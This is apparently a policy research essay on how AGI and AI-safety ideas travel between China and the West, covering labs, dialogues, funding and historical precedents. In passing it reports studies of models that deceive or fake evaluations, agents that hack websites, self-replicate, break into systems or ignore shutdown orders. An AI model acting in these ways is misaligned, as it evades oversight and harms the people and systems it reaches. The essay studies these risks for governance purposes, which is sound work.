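Brian Tse, whom no lab hired, is the clearest case of someone carrying safety concerns between China and the West. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says he was studying at Tsinghua when AlphaGo made him curious about how societies should govern AI. That interest took him to Britain, where he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the release of GPT-2, an early language model. He then returned to Beijing, helped write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia AI. By his account, he was already interested in AI governance before he had contact with Oxford and OpenAI, and his time with them developed that interest.

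Chinese labs recruit people from abroad who can improve their models. China has few jobs for returning researchers who work mainly on safety, so the views of those who return are not representative of views in American labs.

### Papers, essays and products

Texts reach far more people than returnees do, but readers choose what to take from them. *Mandate of AI* reports that when Anthropic published its 245-page system card for Mythos (a report on the model's abilities and risks), people in China who couldn't use the model studied the card to work out how advanced Mythos was. Anthropic had written much of the card to explain the model's dangers.

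Products also influence what labs prioritize. Every researcher Wang met used Claude through some workaround, and she thinks almost every Chinese lab puts coding first partly because competition between ChatGPT and Claude has defined the frontier. The spread of a phrase can be easier to trace. Yao argued in a 2025 blog post that AI had entered its "second half", in which finding the right problems matters more than finding methods. By June 2026 his Tencent colleague Dowson Tong was using the phrase on stage, and Yao complained that people had overused it.

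Chinese labs sometimes use Western methods to address safety problems they have seen in their own agents. A developer who trains agents told Lingua Sinica that the hardest part of the work was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework but also drew on METR, an American non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which uses Concordia's database. Its host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in China that July and found that many of the papers closely matched Western ones. *DeceptionBench* resembles work by Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive AI, and *Evaluation Faking* covers models that behave differently when they recognise a test,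 which Anthropic's researchers have also studied. Similar topics are weak evidence of borrowing, because researchers in both countries test models with similar faults. *R²AI*, whose senior author is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides better evidence by citing a Western research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI in its opening paragraph.

Labenz believes he found one case of an idea arising independently in both countries. At an event connected with the Shanghai conference, a speaker presented a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model, so that the developer could remove those parts or switch them off. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic had published a very similar idea that month. But the American work builds on a paper that has been public since October 2024, so both teams may have started from it. The podcast's staff could not find a published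 version of the Chinese work, which makes it impossible to check what the Chinese team had read.

Labenz also heard that a large Chinese technology company, which he doesn't name, runs an AI agent that reads the American safety debate and writes a report on it every day. The reports would keep the company well informed about Western fears, but it could be following the debate to anticipate its rivals or regulators without finding any of it persuasive.

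### Forums and fiction

LessWrong gave American believers in AGI a place to argue at length for years before the subject was respectable. Afra Wang asked an engineer she calls H whether Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, serves the same purpose. He said "Absolutely", but listed so many differences that his answer was closer to no. Zhihu is the last place for technical discussion because Weibo has declined and WeChat isn't built for public debate, but its design doesn't keep people in long arguments. Wang thinks it rewards confident displays of expertise and in some ways resembles 4chan, an anonymous American message board with a bad reputation.

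H deleted Zhihu soon after ChatGPT came out because he found only second-hand material there. He spent his time on LessWrong instead, discussing what the transformer (the design behind modern language models) really is. He told afraw that people like him had not yet developed today's anxiety about AI doom. So even from LessWrong, he mainly got technical ideas at first. He is also an unusual reader who once studied in California.

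Jordan Schneider suggests that science fiction shaped Western builders. In talking to Thompson, he named Iain M. Banks, whose novel *The Player of Games* is set in a rich, peaceful civilisation that superintelligent machines help to run. If Schneider is right, some builders first pictured life after AGI as children, long before they had evidence that anyone could build it.

Western fiction also reaches China. H loves the television series *Westworld*, and Wang, who grew up in China, says the film *Bicentennial Man* shaped how she thinks about robots. Fiction is therefore a possible common source of ideas, though the evidence here is only one engineer and one writer. Shared fiction also doesn't easily explain why fewer people believe in superintelligence in Shenzhen than in San Francisco.

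### Go-betweens, dialogues and conferences

Concordia AI is the best-documented channel for safety methods. It takes part in Chinese standards committees, helps labs write safety frameworks and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. The framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses American tests for biological risk, so the borrowing can be traced to its source. There is no good evidence on whether Concordia's work made lab leaders more worried.

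The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on joint statements. Zhipu's chief executive signed the statement on red lines in March 2024, and a later meeting produced the Shanghai Consensus Statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. Most of the scientists who attend, such as Andrew Yao, were already worried about catastrophe, so their agreement doesn't show that the meetings persuaded anyone.

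The 2024 statement may have influenced research, however. One of its red lines was AI copying itself without human approval, and that December Chinese researchers published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. The title looks like a reference to the statement, although "red line" is also a stock phrase in Chinese politics.

Much other contact happens in unofficial dialogues. Diplomats call them Track 2 when only private experts take part, and Track 1.5 when officials join without formally representing their governments. Concordia has published a survey of such dialogues between China and Western countries. Because the talks are private, participants can speak freely, but outsiders rarely learn whether anyone changed their mind.

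The World AI Conference in Shanghai is public, but its influence is still hard to trace. Even the *Qiushi* commentary that cited a figure from Geoffrey Hinton is weak evidence of that influence, because he has given similar figures in many places besides the conference.

A much clearer case of copying took place in Beijing a few days before the 2026 conference. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers said they wanted it to be like Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, which host safety researchers from many organisations. They had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and planned to send students abroad and receive foreign residents. In their slides, they credited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and two other American groups.

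American forecasts don't seem to have spread to China along with the methods. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether his colleagues compared estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said they didn't, and wondered whether Americans really did. Nor did they read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about self-improving AI and a race with China, which he called "too political". Robin Li of Baidu has followed the American debate for years, but he predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034 at a time when Elon Musk was predicting 2026. Two people are too few to generalize from, but Chinese lab leaders who cite an American date as their own are hard to find.

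### What the West takes from China

Chinese technical work spreads quickly. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that the median DeepSeek author had 681 citations in 2026, up from 249 a year earlier, partly because other researchers absorbed the company's 2025 papers so fast. (The group of authors had also changed, and many of the citing researchers are presumably Chinese.)

The practice of open release has spread in both directions. H says that Chinese graduates have to learn about open source, while American engineers grow up with it. Liang embraced it, and *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity, reports that he called it more "a cultural practice" than a business one. Chinese labs now supply many of the best open-weight models that American companies use.

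Chinese ideas about safety have had less success abroad. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Zhou presented his 45-degree line, on which safety and capability rise together. Labenz explained it to his American listeners and found it useful, but no Western lab appears to have adopted it. Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers, on the theory that few people can run a very large model at home. Labenz thinks Americans, who ask what the worst person could do with the model itself, dismiss this argument too quickly.

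Western readers mostly depend on a few translators for Chinese views on AGI and safety. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* contains an English translation of Liang's most detailed interview of 2024, and Concordia publishes its reports in both languages. Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch, and he doubts that many American companies follow the Chinese safety debate as closely as the Chinese company with the agent follows the American one.

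### What gets in the way

Language is a barrier mainly for Westerners. Chinese engineers read English papers, and one technician whom Lingua Sinica met wrote his coding instructions in English. Machine translation is lowering the barrier. Google's Gemini, for example, produced Sinica's transcript of Yao's talk.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This makes Chinese engineers less likely to debate informally in person with people from Anthropic, but they can still read Anthropic's papers and meet foreigners in Shanghai.

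Export controls restrict chips, but they also affect which ideas seem relevant. The Moonshot technicians thought they could ignore superintelligence because their company lacked the computing power to build it. The controls therefore give Chinese labs a reason not to take up Western fears.

A lack of money limits how many people in China can work on AI safety full-time. In October 2026 ChinaTalk reported that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", and blamed this mainly on charity law. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law from that year requires foreign non-profits to open a registered office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. Many Chinese non-profits used to get 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but within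 a few years of that law they were getting the same share from domestic sources.

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 percent of the American total. This difference matters because Western AI safety grew out of funding from a few rich people who were willing to support an unusual idea. Chinese donors prefer to fund health and education, which officials already approve of.

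ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250 million to $600 million a year. If all of that came from Americans, it would be about 0.04 to 0.11 percent of American giving. The same share of Chinese giving would be roughly $9 million to $23 million, enough to pay for quite a few researchers. The smaller total of Chinese giving therefore can't fully explain why Chinese donors give AI safety almost nothing. The law and donors' preferences must account for the rest.

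The state pays for most of the existing AI safety work in China, but none of the main state-backed institutions focuses primarily on safety. A ChinaTalk writer who used to live in Beijing met many talented people there who wanted to work on safety full-time, but writes that a graduate who cares about AI risk is still expected to get a "real" job eventually. A state system also favours credentialed people and subjects that officials already accept. In the West, loss of control was for years a subject for outsiders. China has few places where outsiders could work on it, which may be one reason it tends to import ideas about loss of control once they are established.

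ChinaTalk concludes that the main bottleneck is a lack of resources, not ideology. The growth in safety papers supports this, since universities could pay for the research and people did it. But the technicians who called safety research overrated work for a well-funded company, and their objection wasn't about funding.

### DeepSeek and Tencent compared

DeepSeek is evidence against the idea that AGI ambition reached Chinese labs mainly through returning researchers. It is known for hiring people who trained in China, yet its founder, Liang, states the AGI aim more strongly than most Chinese founders. H could think of nobody else in the Chinese industry who was truly committed to it.

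*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025; updated June 2026) traces the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers using OpenAlex, a database that records where researchers worked when they published.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
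| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only a year there. The figures for American experience may also be too high. The database lists some of DeepSeek's authors as now working at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company, which suggests that it combines records of different people with the same name. It also lists a "Wenfeng Liang" who moved repeatedly between the two countries, although DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his career in China. On the other hand, it omits anyone who studied abroad without publishing.

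The numbers are evidence against the idea that people carried these views between the two countries, but weaker evidence than they first appear. Only ten of the 31 researchers who worked on all the papers had spent their whole recorded careers in China, a much lower share than among all the authors. More importantly, where the staff trained can't show where Liang got his goal of AGI, because he chose it before most of them worked for him. In April 2023 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced a new research group to "explore the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek followed a month later.

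People educated entirely in China can still read foreign texts, including every paper OpenAI publishes. In an announcement quoted in a Reuters story by Baptista, High-Flyer promised AI that "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI does the same. The similarity suggests that High-Flyer may have borrowed the wording from OpenAI, but Chinese officials also like to say that technology should benefit all humanity. High-Flyer also quoted the French director François Truffaut in the announcement, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), so whoever wrote it read beyond Chinese sources.

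Liang started buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and one business partner remembers him wanting a cluster of 10,000 chips to train his own models. ChatGPT can't have given him that plan, because it came out in November 2022, but American research might have, since OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT still seems to have influenced what he built and when. Lingua Sinica reports that he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular, and that High-Flyer had earlier experimented with other technologies, including self-driving cars.

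He also had domestic reasons to change course. According to another Fortune (2025) article, High-Flyer moved towards advanced AI while regulators were putting pressure on funds like his. In the 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, Liang said that many of High-Flyer's original team had worked on AI and that AGI was one of the hardest things they could attempt next. Most likely, he already wanted to train large models, perhaps partly because of what he had read, and ChatGPT convinced him that language was the way to do it. On this account, the ideas reached him without anyone returning from California.

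A returnee can change how a lab works, as Yao did at Tencent. Before he arrived, the company's Hunyuan model team cared a great deal about public rankings, according to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*. Yao made users' experience the goal, had the team develop the model together with Tencent's chatbot, and threw out much of the training data because it didn't help the model. According to OhmyNews' *AGI로 가는 길, 텐센트와 딥시크의 공동노선*, Tencent closed its old AI Lab in March 2026 and in July put its language and multimodal models in one department under Yao. That summer it also hired a researcher from xAI and Tian, Yao's former colleague at OpenAI.

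These changes came soon after Yao arrived, so they are better evidence of a person's influence than his career alone. But Tencent presumably hired him because it already wanted change, and it isn't clear that the company has adopted his ambition. He calls the AGI organisation his personal goal, and Tong responded on stage by praising Tencent's realism. CNBC reports that Yao himself thinks China's way forward is smaller models that do basic tasks more consistently, which suits a country short of chips.

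The OhmyNews column argues that Tencent and DeepSeek have ended up with much the same strategy, treating language as the core of intelligence and images mainly as input for it. Tencent still does some research on world models, while Liang says that adding one to a model with an IQ of 100 would raise its IQ only to 105. If two labs with such different recruits share a strategy, returnees can't be the only way technical strategies spread. Published research or each lab's own results could have led both labs to the same approach.

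Neither lab's experience suggests that staff bring concern about safety with them when they change labs. Yao spent more than a year at OpenAI, but the changes 郑 credits to him involve data, evaluation and product design, not the risk of losing control of AI.

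## What the origin of these beliefs means for spreading safety ideas

What would make Chinese labs worry more about losing control of AI depends on where their beliefs come from. Possible approaches include translating more papers for them, waiting for their models to misbehave, and asking the US government to stop talking about winning the AI race.

### What each explanation predicts

If AI researchers get their beliefs mostly from people, papers and shared culture, safety ideas can spread the same way. We would then expect the Chinese researchers who read and meet Westerners most to be the most concerned about safety, however their own models behave. But the argument for racing can spread this way too. Anyone in China who reads Amodei's September essay to learn why AI companies should slow down will also learn that he thinks a Chinese lead would endanger everyone.

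If the beliefs arise independently, papers and conferences will do little to spread them, and labs will grow more concerned as their own models become more capable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the best Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months on cyberattack skills. Chinese labs should therefore have agents capable of something similar between about November 2026 and February 2027, or a little later, because American labs often test their models for months before release. If concern at Chinese labs rises sharply around then without any new campaign from abroad, that would be good evidence that the beliefs arise independently.

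If the beliefs are reactions, Chinese officials will become less interested in restraint when Americans talk of winning and more interested when Americans show restraint. In the two-player game, even the calmer player hurried once it expected its rival to. Trump's posts about staying ahead could likewise make Beijing hurry, even if nobody there accepts his reasons.

If safety ideas were adopted only outwardly, safety statements would become more common before summits, but the rules that companies have to obey would stay the same.

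### Soviet scientists and arms control

The Soviet Union eventually accepted some American ideas about nuclear weapons. In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) credits a group of American scientists and strategists who worked out a theory of arms control around 1960. One of their less obvious conclusions was that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. A country that could stop most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the defences. The group first won over officials in Washington. Its ideas then reached Moscow through negotiations and private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had talked since 1957.

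In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

Transmission seems to explain the treaty, but the other explanations fit it too. The Soviet defences around Moscow had technical problems, so Soviet engineers had their own evidence that such systems worked badly. The United States was also building a more advanced system, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want limits whether or not they accepted the theory.

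Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) provides better evidence because it traces particular proposals from scientists to the leaders who adopted them. Evangelista found that access mattered most. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach a decision-maker, but those who did could see policy change quickly because few other people could block it. In the United States, many more people could get a hearing, but many more could also block the resulting proposals.

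Nuclear testing shows how much this route could achieve. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev and knew many American scientists. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. In 1986 Velikhov helped a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although Soviet officials had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The sensors helped show that outsiders could verify a halt to testing. But the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union ended its halt after 18 months. Scientists could persuade a leader to try restraint, but he didn't keep it up alone, as the reaction explanation predicts.

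China shares some features with the Soviet Union. A small leadership makes the big decisions, scientists fill its advisory bodies, and Andrew Yao and others already meet their Western counterparts. But the Soviet state owned both the weapons and the laboratories, so convincing Gorbachev was nearly enough. Companies develop most of China's frontier models, and they would lose customers if they stopped.

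Adler and Evangelista also studied cooperation that succeeded, but other agreements failed. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed both the missile treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory from the outside. AI may be closer to biological weapons than to missiles in this respect, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model.

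### How China changed its mind on climate

China's change of policy on climate may be a more useful precedent. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how China worried mainly about electricity shortages for years. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on emissions and argued that rich countries should act first. Some Chinese commentators went further and called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back China's development. Beijing now says something similar about American proposals to slow AI.

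Chan ties the turning point to a four-year study by twelve government agencies. Their national assessment, published in 2006, found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply, for instance through worse droughts. The basic science had been available for decades, much of it from abroad. The agencies added evidence of damage inside China, and the leadership already trusted them.

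Even then policy changed slowly. In 2007 President Hu Jintao was still telling foreign audiences that developing countries had to put growth first. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan. Prominent climate denial stopped soon afterwards, though Chan notes that censorship may have contributed.

Chan thinks Chinese leaders sincerely believe climate change is a problem. He argues that if they only wanted to import less oil and gas, they would not work so hard to burn less coal, which China has in abundance. This is a good argument that energy security isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other motives, since coal also causes smog and China earns a lot from selling solar panels and batteries.

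He concludes that Chinese policymakers can take large AI risks seriously without expecting AGI soon, but that they need to see safety as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. An AI equivalent of the 2006 assessment would be an official Chinese study of what runaway agents could do to Chinese banks and power stations. China may have made a start. Writing in the Financial Times, Samm Sacks (2026) of the think tank New America describes a September report linked to the internet regulator that covers attacks on energy, transport and healthcare, as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI.

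Sacks also observes that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home. When Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan, for example, protests by taxi drivers drew the leadership's attention to the threat to drivers' jobs. This supports the prediction that concern follows local events. But the official safety framework of September 2026 drew heavily on incidents at American companies, so an accident abroad may be enough to cause concern if officials can imagine it happening in China.

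Safety ideas are harder to spread for AI than for climate, for at least two reasons. First, cutting emissions gave China an enormous export industry, but a lab earns nothing by holding back a risky model. Second, AI leaves less time. China took 18 years after the UN climate panel was founded to produce its own assessment, and five more to put clean technology at the centre of its economic plan. If a study of AI took even four years, hardly anyone would still be using the models it described.

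### How China answered the calls to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and also asked for chip controls, so Chinese officials received a safety idea together with a demand to stay behind.

The day after Amodei's essay came out, Chinese state media published an article on AI and strategic rivalry by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen had probably written it before the essay appeared, since a minister's article usually takes longer than a day to prepare, but Western newspapers reported it as a reply.

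The foreign ministry replied on Monday with the charges of "fearmongering" and a Cold War playbook that Mint reported. The English report from Xinhua, the state news agency, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), is milder. In it, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warns against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition", but the report doesn't include the Cold War charge. When Guo backed safeguards against loss of control on Tuesday, he added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

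Chinese state media had been suspicious of American motives for months. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) complained that American institutions, technology companies and politicians were smearing Chinese AI. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign that it feared losing. They also expected tighter American controls and thought these would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. So when Amodei asked for chip controls, he did what many Chinese readers already expected of an American.

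The engineers at Chinese labs who told the Wall Street Journal that catastrophe felt remote had a different reason for carrying on. Zilan Qian told the newspaper (in an article carried by Mint) that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She also thinks that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying AI's effects on society. Her first point fits the view that the labs formed their beliefs independently, and implies that concern should grow as Chinese models catch up. Her second suggests that concern might grow more slowly than the models improve.

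Beijing published the new edition of its safety framework on the Monday that Guo made the fear-mongering remark, so it was objecting to Amodei's plan and not to the idea that AI could escape control. Nobody knows how Beijing would have responded if the call for both countries to slow down had left out the chip controls.

### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

The two governments had agreed in May, during Trump's visit to China, to hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). They put their trade negotiators in charge. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first session during trade talks on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trade officials meet often, which should help keep the talks going. But the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University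 expected the arrangement to pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another session in November and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side, and they are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump thinks "artificial" means fake, and said Xi had agreed to the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

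The leaders differed more on substance. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Afterwards Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led by at least a year, and that he was not looking to open its technology to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

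If Chinese interest in safety were mainly a reaction to American talk, these remarks should have weakened it. But two days later Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also reports Bessent's list of possible topics, which included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Beijing was clearly still interested in talking, although agreeing to another meeting is easy.

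The dispute over chips had worsened by the time the leaders met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. That week the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Guo accused the United States of "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but also said "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

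The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", because the technology might be "too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, reported that Xi had asked for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, much as he had in July and September.

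Bessent described a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes and did not want AI to carry out major military actions by itself (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

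Keeping a human in the decision may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The agreement also wouldn't address a commercial lab's agents escaping from a test.

Each side had reasons other than safety to sound cooperative in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Xi needs Trump in order to stop a spiral of export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi's warm words about AI would then be partly outward adoption. Trump was under pressure from a growing number of technology outages at home. If the outages changed his mind about guardrails, he was responding to local incidents, as Chinese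 officials would be expected to do if their safety beliefs had an independent origin.

American talk of winning thus did little to reduce Beijing's willingness to discuss the danger in 2026. It may still affect Beijing's willingness to accept limits, because neither government had yet asked the other for any. The prediction that American restraint would encourage Chinese restraint is untested, because the people who called for a slowdown ran companies and the American president refused.

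### Five routes for safety ideas

Published research and joint work on misuse look like the most promising ways to spread safety ideas for now, because neither requires Chinese labs to already fear losing control of AI.

| Route | Who has to cooperate | How open-weight release affects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared work on misuse | Both governments | Makes it more urgent, since anyone can download a capable model |
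| Published safety research | Only the lab that publishes and the lab that uses it | Limits which methods carry over |
| Demonstrations on Chinese models | Testers, preferably Chinese ones | Makes testing easier |
| Chinese-led standards | Chinese agencies and partner countries | Rules for online services miss downloaded copies |
| Verified agreements | Both governments and their largest labs | Checks have to come before release |

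### Shared work on misuse

After visiting Shanghai in July, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in Asia Society's conference report that Chinese regulators were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control. He expected more from joint efforts against people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Xi's September proposal on misuse suggests Graylin was right about what Beijing would offer. But he was probably too pessimistic about loss of control, because two months later the Chinese framework treated runaway agents as a prominent risk.

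A channel for reporting serious AI-assisted hacking would also carry reports of runaway agents, because the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. When someone breaks into a bank's computers, the bank can't tell at first whether a criminal or an escaped agent is responsible. The overlap is one response to the objection that this route leaves out runaway agents, the danger that safety researchers fear most.

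Another objection is that each government would have to reveal weaknesses to a rival that hacks it. The two governments could start with less sensitive steps, such as agreeing on a list of incident types and on how serious an incident must be before one side calls the other.

### Research that followers can reuse

Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. If they can, an American lab that publishes a way to detect deceptive models also protects the users of Chinese ones, even if nobody at the Chinese lab was worried about deception. Being seven months behind also helps, because by the time a Chinese lab builds a model, American labs have already had some experience with models of similar strength.

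Relying on others to solve alignment is still risky. American labs might not solve it, or might keep the solution to themselves. Some safety methods also make products better, which gives a company a reason not to share them. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research and then helped make chatbots popular. A lab that leaves alignment to its rivals also has fewer people who would notice if a borrowed method stopped working. If every lab uses the same method, a flaw in it could affect them all.

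Much American safety work depends on the company running the model itself, so that it can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. None of this works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and users can also remove the model's own safeguards. The most useful research for Chinese labs that release open weights would therefore be on safeguards that are hard to remove, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. American companies with closed models have less need for such methods, so they may not develop them unless governments or charities pay.

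Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because a lab with few resources is more likely to cut corners on testing. That is plausible, but nothing would stop a lab from using the extra chips to train a stronger model. Graylin also found that the labs generally treat safety as a matter of obeying rules and not as a research priority, which suggests they would use the chips for training. Washington could instead let the labs rent computing power only for safety tests, but the limits it put on remote access in November make that less likely.

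### Demonstrations on Chinese models

The climate precedent suggests that Chinese officials would find evidence about Chinese models more persuasive than warnings about AI in general. Labs may also respond to such evidence, as Moonshot did when it began reviewing its Kimi models. Open weights let foreign researchers test most Chinese models without asking permission.

The main difficulty is who does the testing. After the complaints in People's Daily Online about smears, a critical report from an American agency could easily look like another smear. A Chinese tester would avoid this problem, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory seems well placed to do the work. It runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares open and closed models on hundreds of tests. Paul Triolo argues in the same Asia Society report that the laboratory is a capable tester because it trains large models itself and so knows how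 they are built. Foreign researchers could also send their findings to the developer before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

A company may just fix the fault it has seen and carry on as before, but regulators can have a larger effect. Sacks reports that a new Chinese rule on companion chatbots, which responds to cases of self-harm and suicide, worried companies so much that some removed their AI agents from app stores. If a demonstration led the regulator to write a similar rule for agents that ignore shutdown orders, every developer would have to pay attention.

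### Standards led by China

In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members and headquarters in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to set international rules with the support of developing countries. Nobody in Beijing could dismiss a safety standard from this body as a foreign demand. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai voiced unprompted support for an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

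However, WAICO may do little for safety. Its programme mostly offers training and access to technology, including 5,000 training places over five years, and Western governments have not joined so far. Chatham House points out that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator. A standard that combined shutdown tests with censorship rules would spread censorship along with the tests.

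Graylin answers that countries could recognise each other's tests without adopting each other's rules. An American regulator could, for example, accept a Chinese laboratory's result on whether an agent stops when told to, and ignore its results on forbidden topics. He agrees with sceptics about Beijing's motives, but thinks even a self-interested arrangement could give outsiders a new way to check on Chinese models. This seems right as long as regulators can accept some tests without having to accept the rest.

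### Agreements that each side can check

Under an agreement that both sides could check, each government would slow down only while it could see the other doing the same. This would address an argument Thompson often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't.

Graylin prefers a more modest precedent, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted common rules and signals for avoiding dangerous encounters. It didn't limit how many ships either side could build, and it worked even though both sides expected to remain enemies. The incident channel from September could become something similar if the two governments agree on what to report and how quickly.

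Limits on AI itself would be much harder to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They suggest that AGI might one day help monitor arms control, but that would come too late for an agreement on whether to build it. Inspectors could instead watch the large clusters that frontier training still needs.

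Neither side trusts the other much. The Chinese experts Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. Graylin thinks the US government lacks the officials to run a technical agreement and the political support to sustain one.

Any limit would also have to apply before release, since no inspector can find every copy of a downloaded model. If Beijing limited foreign downloads, as its agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, developers could withdraw a dangerous model and fewer criminals would get hold of it. But foreign researchers could no longer examine the weights of new Chinese models without the kind of agreement that neither government has begun to negotiate.
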